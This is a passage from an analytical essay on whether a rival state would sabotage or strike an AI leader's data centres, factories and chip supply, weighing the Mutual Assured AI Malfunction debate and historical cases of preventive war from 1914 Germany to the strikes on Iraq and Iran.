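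*Conventional strikes* on data centres, power supply or factories would do damage much faster. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that having non-nuclear means could make a rival more likely to attack, because it might expect only a limited war to follow. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that a rival would take the chance. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be more provocative, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

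*Nuclear threats* could back a demand that the leader stop its AI programme, or discourage retaliation for a conventional strike. In the auction that Fearon describes, a rival that cared more about the outcome than the leader did might win either contest. But it would have to convince the leader that it preferred nuclear war to a future that might turn out to be tolerable. Using even a small nuclear weapon against a data centre would give up the main attraction of a limited attack, which is that the leader might not respond with nuclear weapons.

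### How the targets change

The most useful targets change as the gap goes on:

| Stage in the invented timeline | Most useful targets | What a successful attack achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Before month 0 | Computing and chip supply | Postpones the AI lead |
| Months 0 to 24 | Factories and power supply | Postpones the new weapons |
| Months 24 to 48 | Factories and the new forces | Weakens the leader's military for a time |

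Before month 0, the leader needs enormous amounts of computing to train the model that will put it ahead. After that, it can store copies of the model's files in many places. It can also run copies at separate sites, because AI workers on different problems need little contact with one another. Bombing data centres would then reduce the number of AI workers, but the leader would keep the model. The leader can't copy missile plants or power stations this way.

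The leader can replace destroyed robot factories, and can do so faster as its industry grows. Destroying half of them sets the leader back by one doubling. In the schedule based on Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, that delay is a year at the start but only three months by the seventh doubling. By then the rival would also have to destroy far more factories to reach half. The rival would do better to attack a part of the supply chain that has few plants and takes years to rebuild, such as chipmaking.

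In the bargaining example in which an attack only postponed the shift in power, the rival had to set the leader back by six years for the attack to be worthwhile. Based on figures from TSMC's chief executive, a new chip plant takes three to five years to reach full output, and most other facilities take less time. By that standard, no single attack would be worthwhile.

But the example assumed that the rival made no progress during the delay. If a rival seven months behind in AI delayed the leader by a year and kept working, it would then be five months ahead. The leader would presumably strike back at the rival's data centres, however, and if both lost a year, the leader would still be seven months ahead.

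*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete. It also has little AI industry to lose to retaliation. But it couldn't use an extra year to catch up. It would have to keep attacking, or use the year to make its nuclear forces harder to destroy.

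A late attack would therefore probably only delay the leader. To reverse the lead, the rival would have to force the leader to accept lasting limits on its AI. A leader that had lost some factories but kept its models and nuclear weapons would have little reason to agree.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence. If the United States began a project that might give it dominance, China would threaten to disable the project, and the United States would do the same if China began one. Each would expect sabotage, so neither would try for dominance.

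Wildeford and Delaney break this argument into steps. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. China would rather risk war than be dominated by the United States, and the United States would rather restrain its AI than fight China, so both would hold back.

The threatened response would escalate in stages, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI projects, and finally to attacks on other assets. Starting small gives the other state a chance to back down. The main red line would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. States would also press each other to allow inspections, and would keep their own projects vulnerable to sabotage.

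Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but the motive they describe is mostly preventive.

#### Would anyone know when to act?

Critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival's AI progress had gone far enough to warrant an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually. If AI does 60 percent of a lab's research one month, 65 percent the next and 70 percent the month after, China has no obvious point at which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the problem of "salami slicing", as does Abecassis. Abecassis adds that AI tends to improve in many areas at once, so a model meant for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research.

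Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised similar objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after the proposal appeared. Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with almost paranoid attention, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. A state is supposed to get its rival to accept inspections by threatening to attack if the rival crosses the line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

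#### Would the threat deter anyone?

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy a project may also fail to persuade a government to give it up. Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping would leave a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it would lose the programme either way. A government that thought it had even a 30 percent chance of escaping sabotage might well carry on.

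Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a determined state without stopping it. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. If he is right, *deterrence by denial* (making an action likely to fail) would be too weak. States would have to turn to *deterrence by punishment* (threatening other things the enemy values), which carries a much greater risk of war.

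Mazarr also objects that a state could prevent an attack once it had superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly holds that an attack would have to come before the superintelligence exists. Both arguments leave out the gap between software and fielded military power, because a state that has just built a superintelligence still has its old air defences. Unless that state could cripple its rival's forces with a cyberattack, the rival could still launch missiles months later, though too late to destroy the model.

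#### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these objections apply to any race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading, because MAIM doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike. Nor does the victim need to be able to identify the saboteur, since the risk of sabotage is a deterrent either way.

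They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They say most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If a state continued anyway, the threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on protection, and protecting its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

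The first part of the reply is largely right, since a critic who calls MAIM unstable still has to show that the alternative is safer. The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because attacks that cause blackouts are obvious and rare, whereas AI research goes on every day. Stronger security doesn't prove hostile intentions either, since any sensible lab would protect its models from criminals and terrorists. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, deterrence by sabotage largely requires security good enough to keep such groups out but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. That level would be hard to reach deliberately, and harder to maintain as AI improved.

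Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. By the same reasoning, a rival could draw a line later, at a visible part of the build-out such as putting thousands of missile interceptors into orbit. There would be little doubt about when the leader had crossed that line, but enforcing it would probably mean bombing factories or shooting down satellites, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary war.

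### Dispersal and hardening

The leader can make an attack less useful by spreading out its facilities (*dispersal*) or protecting them (*hardening*). Suppose the rival can mount 50 strikes, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the leader keeps all its computing at ten large sites, the rival can strike each site five times and will almost certainly destroy them all. If the leader instead divides the computing equally among 200 small sites, the rival destroys about 45 and leaves 77.5 percent of the computing intact. A year-long project would then take about fifteen and a half months.

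Small sites may be as useful as large ones for running copies of a finished model, but a training run spread across distant sites can lose time because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Spreading computing across more sites also requires more guards and gives spies more ways in. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Chip plants are even harder to disperse than data centres because each needs many specialised machines and suppliers. A leader could therefore protect its models from attack fairly early and still have vulnerable chip plants for years.

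Analysts disagree about whether better protection makes war less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and Mazarr want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, because a rival that can't achieve much by attacking has less reason to try. Mazarr would combine this with mutual promises of restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think better protection could make war more likely, because a state that can't disable a rival's project may panic.

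*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. This concern is reasonable while the protection is incomplete. A leader that secured its networks but left its computing in ten large sites would be in roughly this position, because its rival could no longer send a warning by corrupting a training run and would have to choose between a missile attack and doing nothing. Dispersing the computing before securing the networks, or at the same time, would reduce that danger, though moving computing takes much longer than repairing software.

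### Taiwan

By common estimates, Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. That share is falling as TSMC opens plants in Arizona, but an attack on Taiwan could still stop most of the growth in the leader's computing power without hitting any data centre in the United States. If the United States is the leader and China the rival, fear of AI could add to the existing reasons for a war over Taiwan.

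An American lead in AI could give China two reasons to attack Taiwan. American export controls already deny Chinese companies many of the best chips, so Beijing might calculate that the United States would lose more than China if Taiwan's chip plants stopped production. China may also expect its chances in a war over Taiwan to worsen once the United States fields new weapons. If the Chinese government meant to take the island eventually, it would then have a reason to act before those weapons arrived, even if it had no interest in the chip plants.

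Invading Taiwan to capture the plants would make little sense. A captured plant would still need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and engineers who know how to run it. Either side might also destroy the plants to keep them from the other. A blockade would leave the plants standing but could cut off their fuel and materials. Either course would risk war with the United States. Abecassis explains that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, but keeps open the possibility of military intervention and severe economic penalties.

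Losing TSMC's plants in Taiwan would hurt both sides. They make most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs rely on. Phones, cars and cloud services in both countries also depend on Taiwanese chips, so the economic damage would reach far beyond AI.

An attack that stopped Taiwanese chip production would not remove an American lead, because the United States would keep the chips it had. On Elbaum's estimates, the American advantage over China amounts to about 60 percent of the world's high-end AI computing. If China's own plants added computing equal to 5 percent of today's world total each year and the United States added none, China would need twelve years to catch up, or less if old American chips wore out faster than Chinese ones. With the Arizona plants running, China would need longer and might never catch up. Many of the leader's first new weapons would use older kinds of chip that other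 countries also make, so the attack might not delay them much.

An attack on Taiwan's chip industry would hurt the United States most before it had an AI lead, when it still needed new chips to train the model that would put it ahead. The attack would also do less harm as TSMC expands in Arizona. That expansion could tempt China to act sooner, but it gives the United States less reason to fight for the island's factories, so China may do better to wait if it mainly wants Taiwan itself.

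## What happened in earlier gaps of this kind?

Governments have often foreseen another state's strength years before that state could use it. Some attacked in the meantime, while others built up their own forces or waited. None of these cases involved AI, but they are the best evidence of how real governments act in the position of the rival in the invented timeline.

| Coming advantage | Known from | Usable from | What the threatened state did |
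|---|---|---|---|
| German battle fleet | 1898 | About 1914 | Britain built more ships and found allies |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | The United States did not attack |
| Chinese atomic bomb | About 1960 | 1964 | The United States considered attacking and did not |
| Larger Russian army | 1913 | 1917 | Germany went to war in 1914 |
| Larger American navy | 1940 | 1943 onwards | Japan attacked in 1941 |
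| Iraqi atomic bomb | 1970s | Disputed | Israel bombed the reactor in 1981 |
| Iranian atomic bomb | 2002 | Disputed | Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 |

### Tirpitz's danger zone

Germany set out in 1898 to build a battle fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, and in 1900 it greatly enlarged the plan. *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from the Imperial Naval Office that February, explains the reasoning. Germany could never match Britain's overseas bases, but Britain had no army to protect the home islands if its home fleet lost a battle. A German fleet strong enough to threaten the home fleet would therefore make Germany safe from British attack. The 1898 naval law would give Germany a battle fleet a third as strong as Britain's, and the 1900 amendment would raise this to two-thirds. Many naval strategists thought a fleet of that size had an even chance of winning.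 The planners did not expect Britain to widen its lead again, because it would have to spend so much replacing old ships.

Until the German fleet was strong enough, Britain could destroy it. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone", and in 1909 he expected it to last about five more years, according to *The Tirpitz Danger Zone* (2021), a post on the history blog Roads to the Great War. Before any war he wanted more submarines and 60 percent as many dreadnoughts as Britain. He also wanted larger North Sea harbours, forts on the island of Heligoland to protect them, and a wider Kiel Canal so that the biggest ships could move quickly between the Baltic and the North Sea. The canal was not ready until June 1914. Much of the delay therefore came from work on the harbours, forts and canal, which faster shipbuilding would not have shortened.

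German leaders had in mind the events of 1807, when the Royal Navy bombarded neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it out of French hands. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) describes the German claim that Britain would do the same to Germany. In late 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new head of the Royal Navy, suggested seizing the German fleet at Kiel, and the minister responsible for the navy told the prime minister that Fisher meant it. But the Admiralty's files contain no study of such an attack. Fisher also told a journalist he barely knew about his suggestion, which suggests that he mainly wanted Berlin to hear of it.

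German leaders heard the British threat. After hostile articles in the British press in the autumn of 1904, the Kaiser quietly prepared for a British attack in the spring of 1905, and his army and navy staffs worked on a plan to seize Denmark and block the way into the Baltic. The British ambassador could hardly believe that the Germans were serious. His reaction fits Van Evera's remark that states seldom see themselves as a threat to others. The episode also shows that a threat meant to deter can be dangerous during a gap, because Germany feared an attack that Britain had not planned and prepared to occupy a neutral country if war broke out.

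Britain never attacked, mainly because it had the better option of outbuilding Germany. It was richer, had more shipyards, and did not have to pay for a large army. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, including the ones Germany had just built. Britain also settled its disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Germany had hoped that its fleet would make it an attractive ally for Britain, but according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the plan failed.

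By the blog's count, Germany had 22 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in August 1914, about three-quarters of Britain's 29 (other counts give Germany fewer battlecruisers). Germany had passed its 60 percent target and the canal was open, so the danger zone should have been over. But the fleet spent most of the First World War in harbour, because its admirals still did not think it could win a full battle. A state can reach the date by which it planned to be secure and find that it isn't, because its rival kept building. Britain was already ahead at sea, though, and a rival that trails in AI and has less industry could not count on outbuilding the leader.

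### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, both had reason to fear the future, the Soviet Union because the American arsenal was growing and the United States because it knew it would eventually lose its monopoly.

For most of the time that only the United States had atomic bombs, it had too few to win a war quickly. According to the US government's declassified count, it had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Technicians had to assemble the early bombs by hand, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself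 make the Soviet Union surrender and would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The Soviet Union did not attack during this gap. It kept a large army in central Europe, which made Western Europe a kind of hostage, and spent heavily on its own bomb. Its spies in the American project supplied the design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. Catching up took four years and cost far less than a war. This gives some support to the view that a rival in AI would copy rather than attack, but the Soviet Union had also just lost more than 20 million people and was in no condition to start another war.

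Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let an unfriendly power make atomic weapons. If such a power began making them, the United States would "destroy its capacity to make them before it had progressed enough to threaten us" (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*). Almost nobody in government tried to turn this idea of preventive attack into policy.

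The United States had several reasons not to attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test. The army was sending its soldiers home, the United States had few bombs, and American planners did not know where most of the Soviet facilities were. They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The estimate gives some support to Bas and Coe's explanation that the United States held back partly because it thought the Soviet bomb was far off. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States did not attack after the test either.

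Public calls for preventive war grew louder after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned him. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of the period, had rejected a surprise attack that April because it probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and would be repugnant to many Americans. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some members of the American elite kept calling for strikes in the 1950s. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate, at least against American allies.

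### China's bomb

China's nuclear programme is a case of a weak state building a single, frightening weapon while a much stronger one watched. Mao Zedong approved the full-scale programme in January 1955, and the Soviet Union helped until relations broke down in 1959. The United States learned of the programme slowly. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Washington knew and what it considered doing.

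In December 1960 American intelligence analysts thought China would most likely test its first bomb in 1963. They had few photographs, because the main sites lay deep inside the country and satellite images had only just become available. They also assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, and American analysts were startled that it used enriched uranium. Bombing only the plutonium reactor could not have prevented the test. A rival that bombed the AI leader's largest data centre might make the same mistake if the important research was happening elsewhere.

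President Kennedy was more alarmed than his analysts. One adviser recalled that he saw a Chinese test as likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". He wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities, which he thought numbered only a couple. His officials approached Moscow about acting together, and when Khrushchev refused, they studied acting without him. They drew up contingency plans for air attacks and in 1963 discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, a general and the son of Taiwan's president. The National Security Archive (2001) lists bombing and covert paramilitary operations among the options, and Fuhrmann also lists tactical nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all of this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The contingency plans make that hard to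 accept, though they do not prove that Kennedy would have ordered an attack.

Officials were alarmed about a Chinese bomb during Kennedy's first two years, but no one in the government had prepared a full study of what it would change. Robert Johnson of the State Department completed one in late 1963 and concluded that the bomb would change rather little. He expected China to remain far weaker than the United States even if it had intercontinental missiles, a gap he called "this basic asymmetry" (quoted in *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, The Diplomat, 2017). He thought border clashes and revolutionary wars would continue as before. He also showed that the United States would suffer serious political damage if it acted without Moscow.

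Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, liked the study, but the title of the Diplomat article overstates its influence. Bundy was still drawn to force after reading the arguments against it. By the autumn of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviet Union was still refusing to join in. After the test, officials kept discussing force, but only as a response to Chinese aggression.

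Everyone already knew what an atomic bomb could do, so Johnson could argue that the shift in power would be small. A government would find it much harder to reach a similar conclusion about a rival's AI, because nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would give its owner a modest advantage or a decisive one.

The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react, and the answer was discouraging. By then China had been testing nuclear bombs for almost five years and could probably have dropped a few on Soviet cities. The Soviet Union and China began to negotiate in October. The Soviet Union had perhaps 200 times as many warheads as China and still did not attack, so even a small, primitive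 arsenal may have been enough to deter it.

### Germany in 1914

Germany was the rising power at sea, but its generals thought it was about to fall behind on land. Russia had been recovering since its defeat by Japan in 1905. In 1913 it drew up the Great Programme, which would enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 percent by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border much faster. The German war plan depended on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its army. The German general staff feared that by 1917 Russia would assemble its army too quickly for the plan to work.

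At a meeting with the Kaiser on 8 December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait and, according to the Danish historian Michael Clemmesen, cited the unfinished Kiel Canal and the base at Heligoland to counter Moltke. The army's prospects were getting worse each year and the navy's were getting better, so the two services recommended opposite policies. A government ahead or behind in AI could divide similarly if its cyber command expected to gain from delay and its missile forces expected to lose from it.

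The canal reopened in June 1914, the same month a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne. A few weeks earlier, according to a later account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke had urged him to bring about an early war, because Russia would finish arming in two or three years. In July Germany promised Austria full support against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on it on 1 August.

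Historians still disagree about Germany's motive. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted the war and hoped to dominate Europe by winning it. Others think the leaders were gambling that Russia would back down and leave Austria with a local victory, and that the general war was a miscalculation. In *The Sleepwalkers*, Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility across several governments, including those of Russia and France. Germany's decisions in the last days before the war were also partly preemptive, because its plan required an attack on France almost at once after Russia mobilised.

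Some of these explanations are compatible. The Russian programme gave Berlin a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917, and so to accept risks in July that it might otherwise have refused. This is close to Fearon's view that fear of Russia mattered but would not have produced a war without other causes. No one can know whether Germany would have attacked before 1917 without the assassination.

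Germany had passed up better chances to fight before 1914. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, while Germany was in a dispute with France over Morocco. Some German leaders thought it was the perfect moment for war. The Kaiser, his chancellor and Tirpitz resisted them, partly because of the danger from the Royal Navy. If relative military strength had decided when the war began, it should have started in 1905.

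### Japan in 1941

Japan's case is the closest of these to an attack during a leader's build-out. In July 1940, a month after France fell, the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which enlarged the navy by about 70 percent and authorised 18 new aircraft carriers. The act was public, but most of the ships would not be ready before 1943. Japanese naval planners put their fleet at about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941, and expected the ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Because the steep falls would come only after 1942, the bargaining model, applied to naval strength alone, predicts an attack in 1942 or shortly before, and Japan attacked on 7 December 1941.

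The oil embargo explains the date at least as well. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off the oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had roughly two years' supply in storage, less if it went to war. To regain access to American oil, it would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China over the previous four years. During the autumn its government decided to fight instead and seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

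Historians who stress the embargo can point out that the naval act was already a year old when the embargo began and had not led Japan to choose war. Others give more weight to the war in China, which the army refused to abandon, or to Germany's victories, which had left the French, Dutch and British colonies in Asia poorly defended. But the naval programme made all these problems worse. Japan could otherwise have hoped to survive a year or two of shortages and see how the war in Europe turned out, but each year of waiting now meant facing a stronger American fleet. The preventive motive seems to have been necessary, or nearly so, for Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, though it is hard to separate from the fear of running out of fuel.

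The embargo also matters for the options in the last section. American officials meant it partly as a way to restrain Japan without fighting, but it gave Tokyo a second deadline, much closer than the first. If a leader in AI cut its rival off from chips to keep its lead, it could likewise shorten how long the rival felt it could wait.

The attack on Pearl Harbor did not prevent the American naval build-up, because the new fleet was still in shipyards that Japanese aircraft could not reach. The attack sank or damaged eight battleships, six of which returned to service, and more than a dozen large carriers joined the US Navy before the war ended. Japan's leaders knew that they could not stop this production. They hoped to take so much territory in the first year that the United States would accept a compromise peace, but the attack made Americans far less willing to do so. A threatened state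 can therefore start a preventive war even when it cannot remove the threat, if it persuades itself that the enemy will lose the will to fight.

### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 was much smaller, and its preventive purpose is not in dispute. Iraq had bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France in the 1970s. According to Fuhrmann, Israel proposed to Iran in 1977 that they attack the reactor together, and Iran declined. In September 1980, after Iraq had invaded Iran, Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

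Iraq was years away from a bomb, and international inspectors were monitoring the reactor. Israel attacked when it did largely because bombing the reactor once it was operating might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Malin quotes the prime minister, Menachem Begin: "We chose this moment: now, not later, because later may be too late." Israel's deadline was the point at which the reactor would become too dangerous to bomb, which came long before Iraq could have had a weapon. A rival would face the same kind of deadline if an AI leader were about to disperse its models.

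People still disagree about whether the raid worked. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later said that before the attack "we were only dabbling", and that Iraq then spent heavily on the programme for ten years. He may have exaggerated how little Iraq was doing before 1981. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. Iraq's secret effort relied on enriching uranium, which did not require the Osirak reactor. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when a war and then inspections ended the effort. But the war began because Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor before it started operating, and Syria did not rebuild it.

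Iran was a harder target because its programme was spread over many sites. Years before the recent strikes, Fuhrmann named six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran back significantly, and judged such an attack much less likely to succeed than a strike on a single reactor. Iran's secret enrichment work had become public in 2002, so its rivals had watched the programme for more than two decades before they attacked.

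Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could fairly quickly have enriched to the 90 percent usually used in weapons. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, but the Israeli government said the danger was close. The attack was preventive if the American assessment was right, and at least partly preemptive if the Israeli one was.

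Israel also had an opportunity to attack that might not last. In 2024 it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to retaliate for such an attack. Fear about the future and this temporary advantage were both reasons to attack, and it is difficult to say which mattered more.

The results were hard to measure. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium had gone. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, in a wider war that also targeted Iran's leaders and missile forces. Abecassis's account of sabotage would lead us to expect a repeat attack, because damage to buildings only delays a state that keeps its knowledge and determination. But Iran, unlike a nuclear-armed leader in AI,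 could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which made a second attack much easier to contemplate.

### How often states attack

A fair estimate also needs less famous cases than these. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to collect every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then tested statistically which conditions made these events more likely. Their data cover only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

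States were more likely to attack or consider attacking another state when they had fought it before, when its government was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policies. For previous violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Previous conflict almost certainly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the choice of cases.

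Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters states. Individual cases suggest otherwise. In his later survey, Fuhrmann reports that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. Indian officials dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because they expected international condemnation. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007, though he thought the mission itself would be easy.

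Costs may look unimportant in the study because it treats serious consideration of an attack much like an attack. It therefore counts Kennedy's planning in 1963 and Israel's raid in 1981 as the same kind of event. If high costs seldom stop governments from planning attacks but often stop them from carrying them out, a measure that combines the two will hide the effect of costs. The decision to carry out an attack is the one that matters for a nuclear-armed leader in AI.

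The survey also describes many plans that were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and cancelled it at the last minute, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian facilities in 1984. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Most of the attacks that did happen took place during wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on the heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on Bushehr in the 1980s. Fuhrmann counts only two attacks up to 2007 that came "from the blue", both by Israel.

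Peacetime strikes seem to have caused modest delays, and wartime strikes have been less effective, often because the attacker did not know where the important targets were. The more successful attacks came well before the weapon was close to completion, when the programme depended on one or two buildings. At that stage, the attacker also has the weakest evidence of a threat and the most difficulty justifying the attack. If the same pattern holds for AI, an attack on a programme would work best before the lead exists.

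In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), written when Americans were worried about the vulnerability of their missile silos, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states really attack because they have a temporary advantage. He was largely sceptical. He argued that leaders often let the most favourable moment pass, as Germany did in 1905 and the United States did when it had nuclear superiority after 1945. When leaders do go to war, he argued, political pressures usually explain the timing better than the military balance does.

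Lebow's scepticism applies best to states that believe they have time. Germany in 1905 could expect other chances, and the United States in 1948 expected several more years of nuclear monopoly. Japan in late 1941 had no such expectation. Lebow's examples are good evidence against the idea that any window of opportunity leads to war, but weaker evidence about a government that believes it has reached its last one.

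### The limits of the record

Historians study wars more than quiet years, so the cases people know about are not typical (*selection bias*). Suppose states attacked in five of 100 windows in the past century. If books describe those five and the five most dramatic near misses, a reader will conclude that half of all windows lead to an attack, when the true figure is 5 percent. The table at the start of this section has this problem, since four of its seven cases ended in an attack.

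A list of programmes can also understate the danger of preventive attack. Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of preventive war can stop a state from arming at all. A state that never starts a programme doesn't appear in the list, so a low rate of attack could mean that the danger was real and the potential targets backed down. Secrecy also distorts the record, because governments that nearly attacked may keep the documents closed for decades. William Foster's account of Kennedy's remarks about the anonymous airplane stayed classified for 30 years, and no comparable set of Soviet or Chinese records is open.

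The cases also differ from an AI gap in ways that make it doubtful they should be counted together. In the attacks on nuclear programmes, the attacker usually had much better conventional forces than its target. A rival in the AI gap would probably be attacking a state that is already its equal or superior. Germany and Japan did attack strong enemies, but before nuclear weapons existed. Iraq is a partial exception, because it fired Scud missiles towards Dimona in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons. But Iraq was retaliating in a war it was losing, the missiles landed far from the reactor, and Israel's arsenal was decades old.

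No state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed great power to stop its rise, though one might have on perhaps four occasions. The United States watched the Soviet nuclear arsenal grow in the early 1950s, and both superpowers watched China's grow in the late 1960s. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union faced Ronald Reagan's project to shoot down missiles from space, which threatened to make Soviet missiles useless.

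Four peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that the risk of attack was low. If each occasion had carried an independent 30 percent chance of attack, the chance of all four passing peacefully would still have been 24 percent. With a 50 percent risk each time, it would have been 1 in 16. The occasions were not really independent, because the same two superpowers were involved throughout and learned from each crisis. The last was also the only one in which the threatened state had strong reason to fear that its whole nuclear deterrent would stop working. The Soviet Union responded by planning decoys and more warheads, its scientists came to doubt that the shield was feasible, and the United States never built it.

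## Is the gap when attack is most likely?

No state has attacked a nuclear-armed great power to stop its rise, so there is no precedent for judging when a rival would be most likely to attack a leader in AI. Some writers expect the danger to peak before anyone has the lead, because an attack would achieve the most then. It might instead peak during the gap, when the rival can see the lead but the leader still lacks new weapons. Or it might peak after the leader has won its position, when the leader might attack to stop others from catching up.

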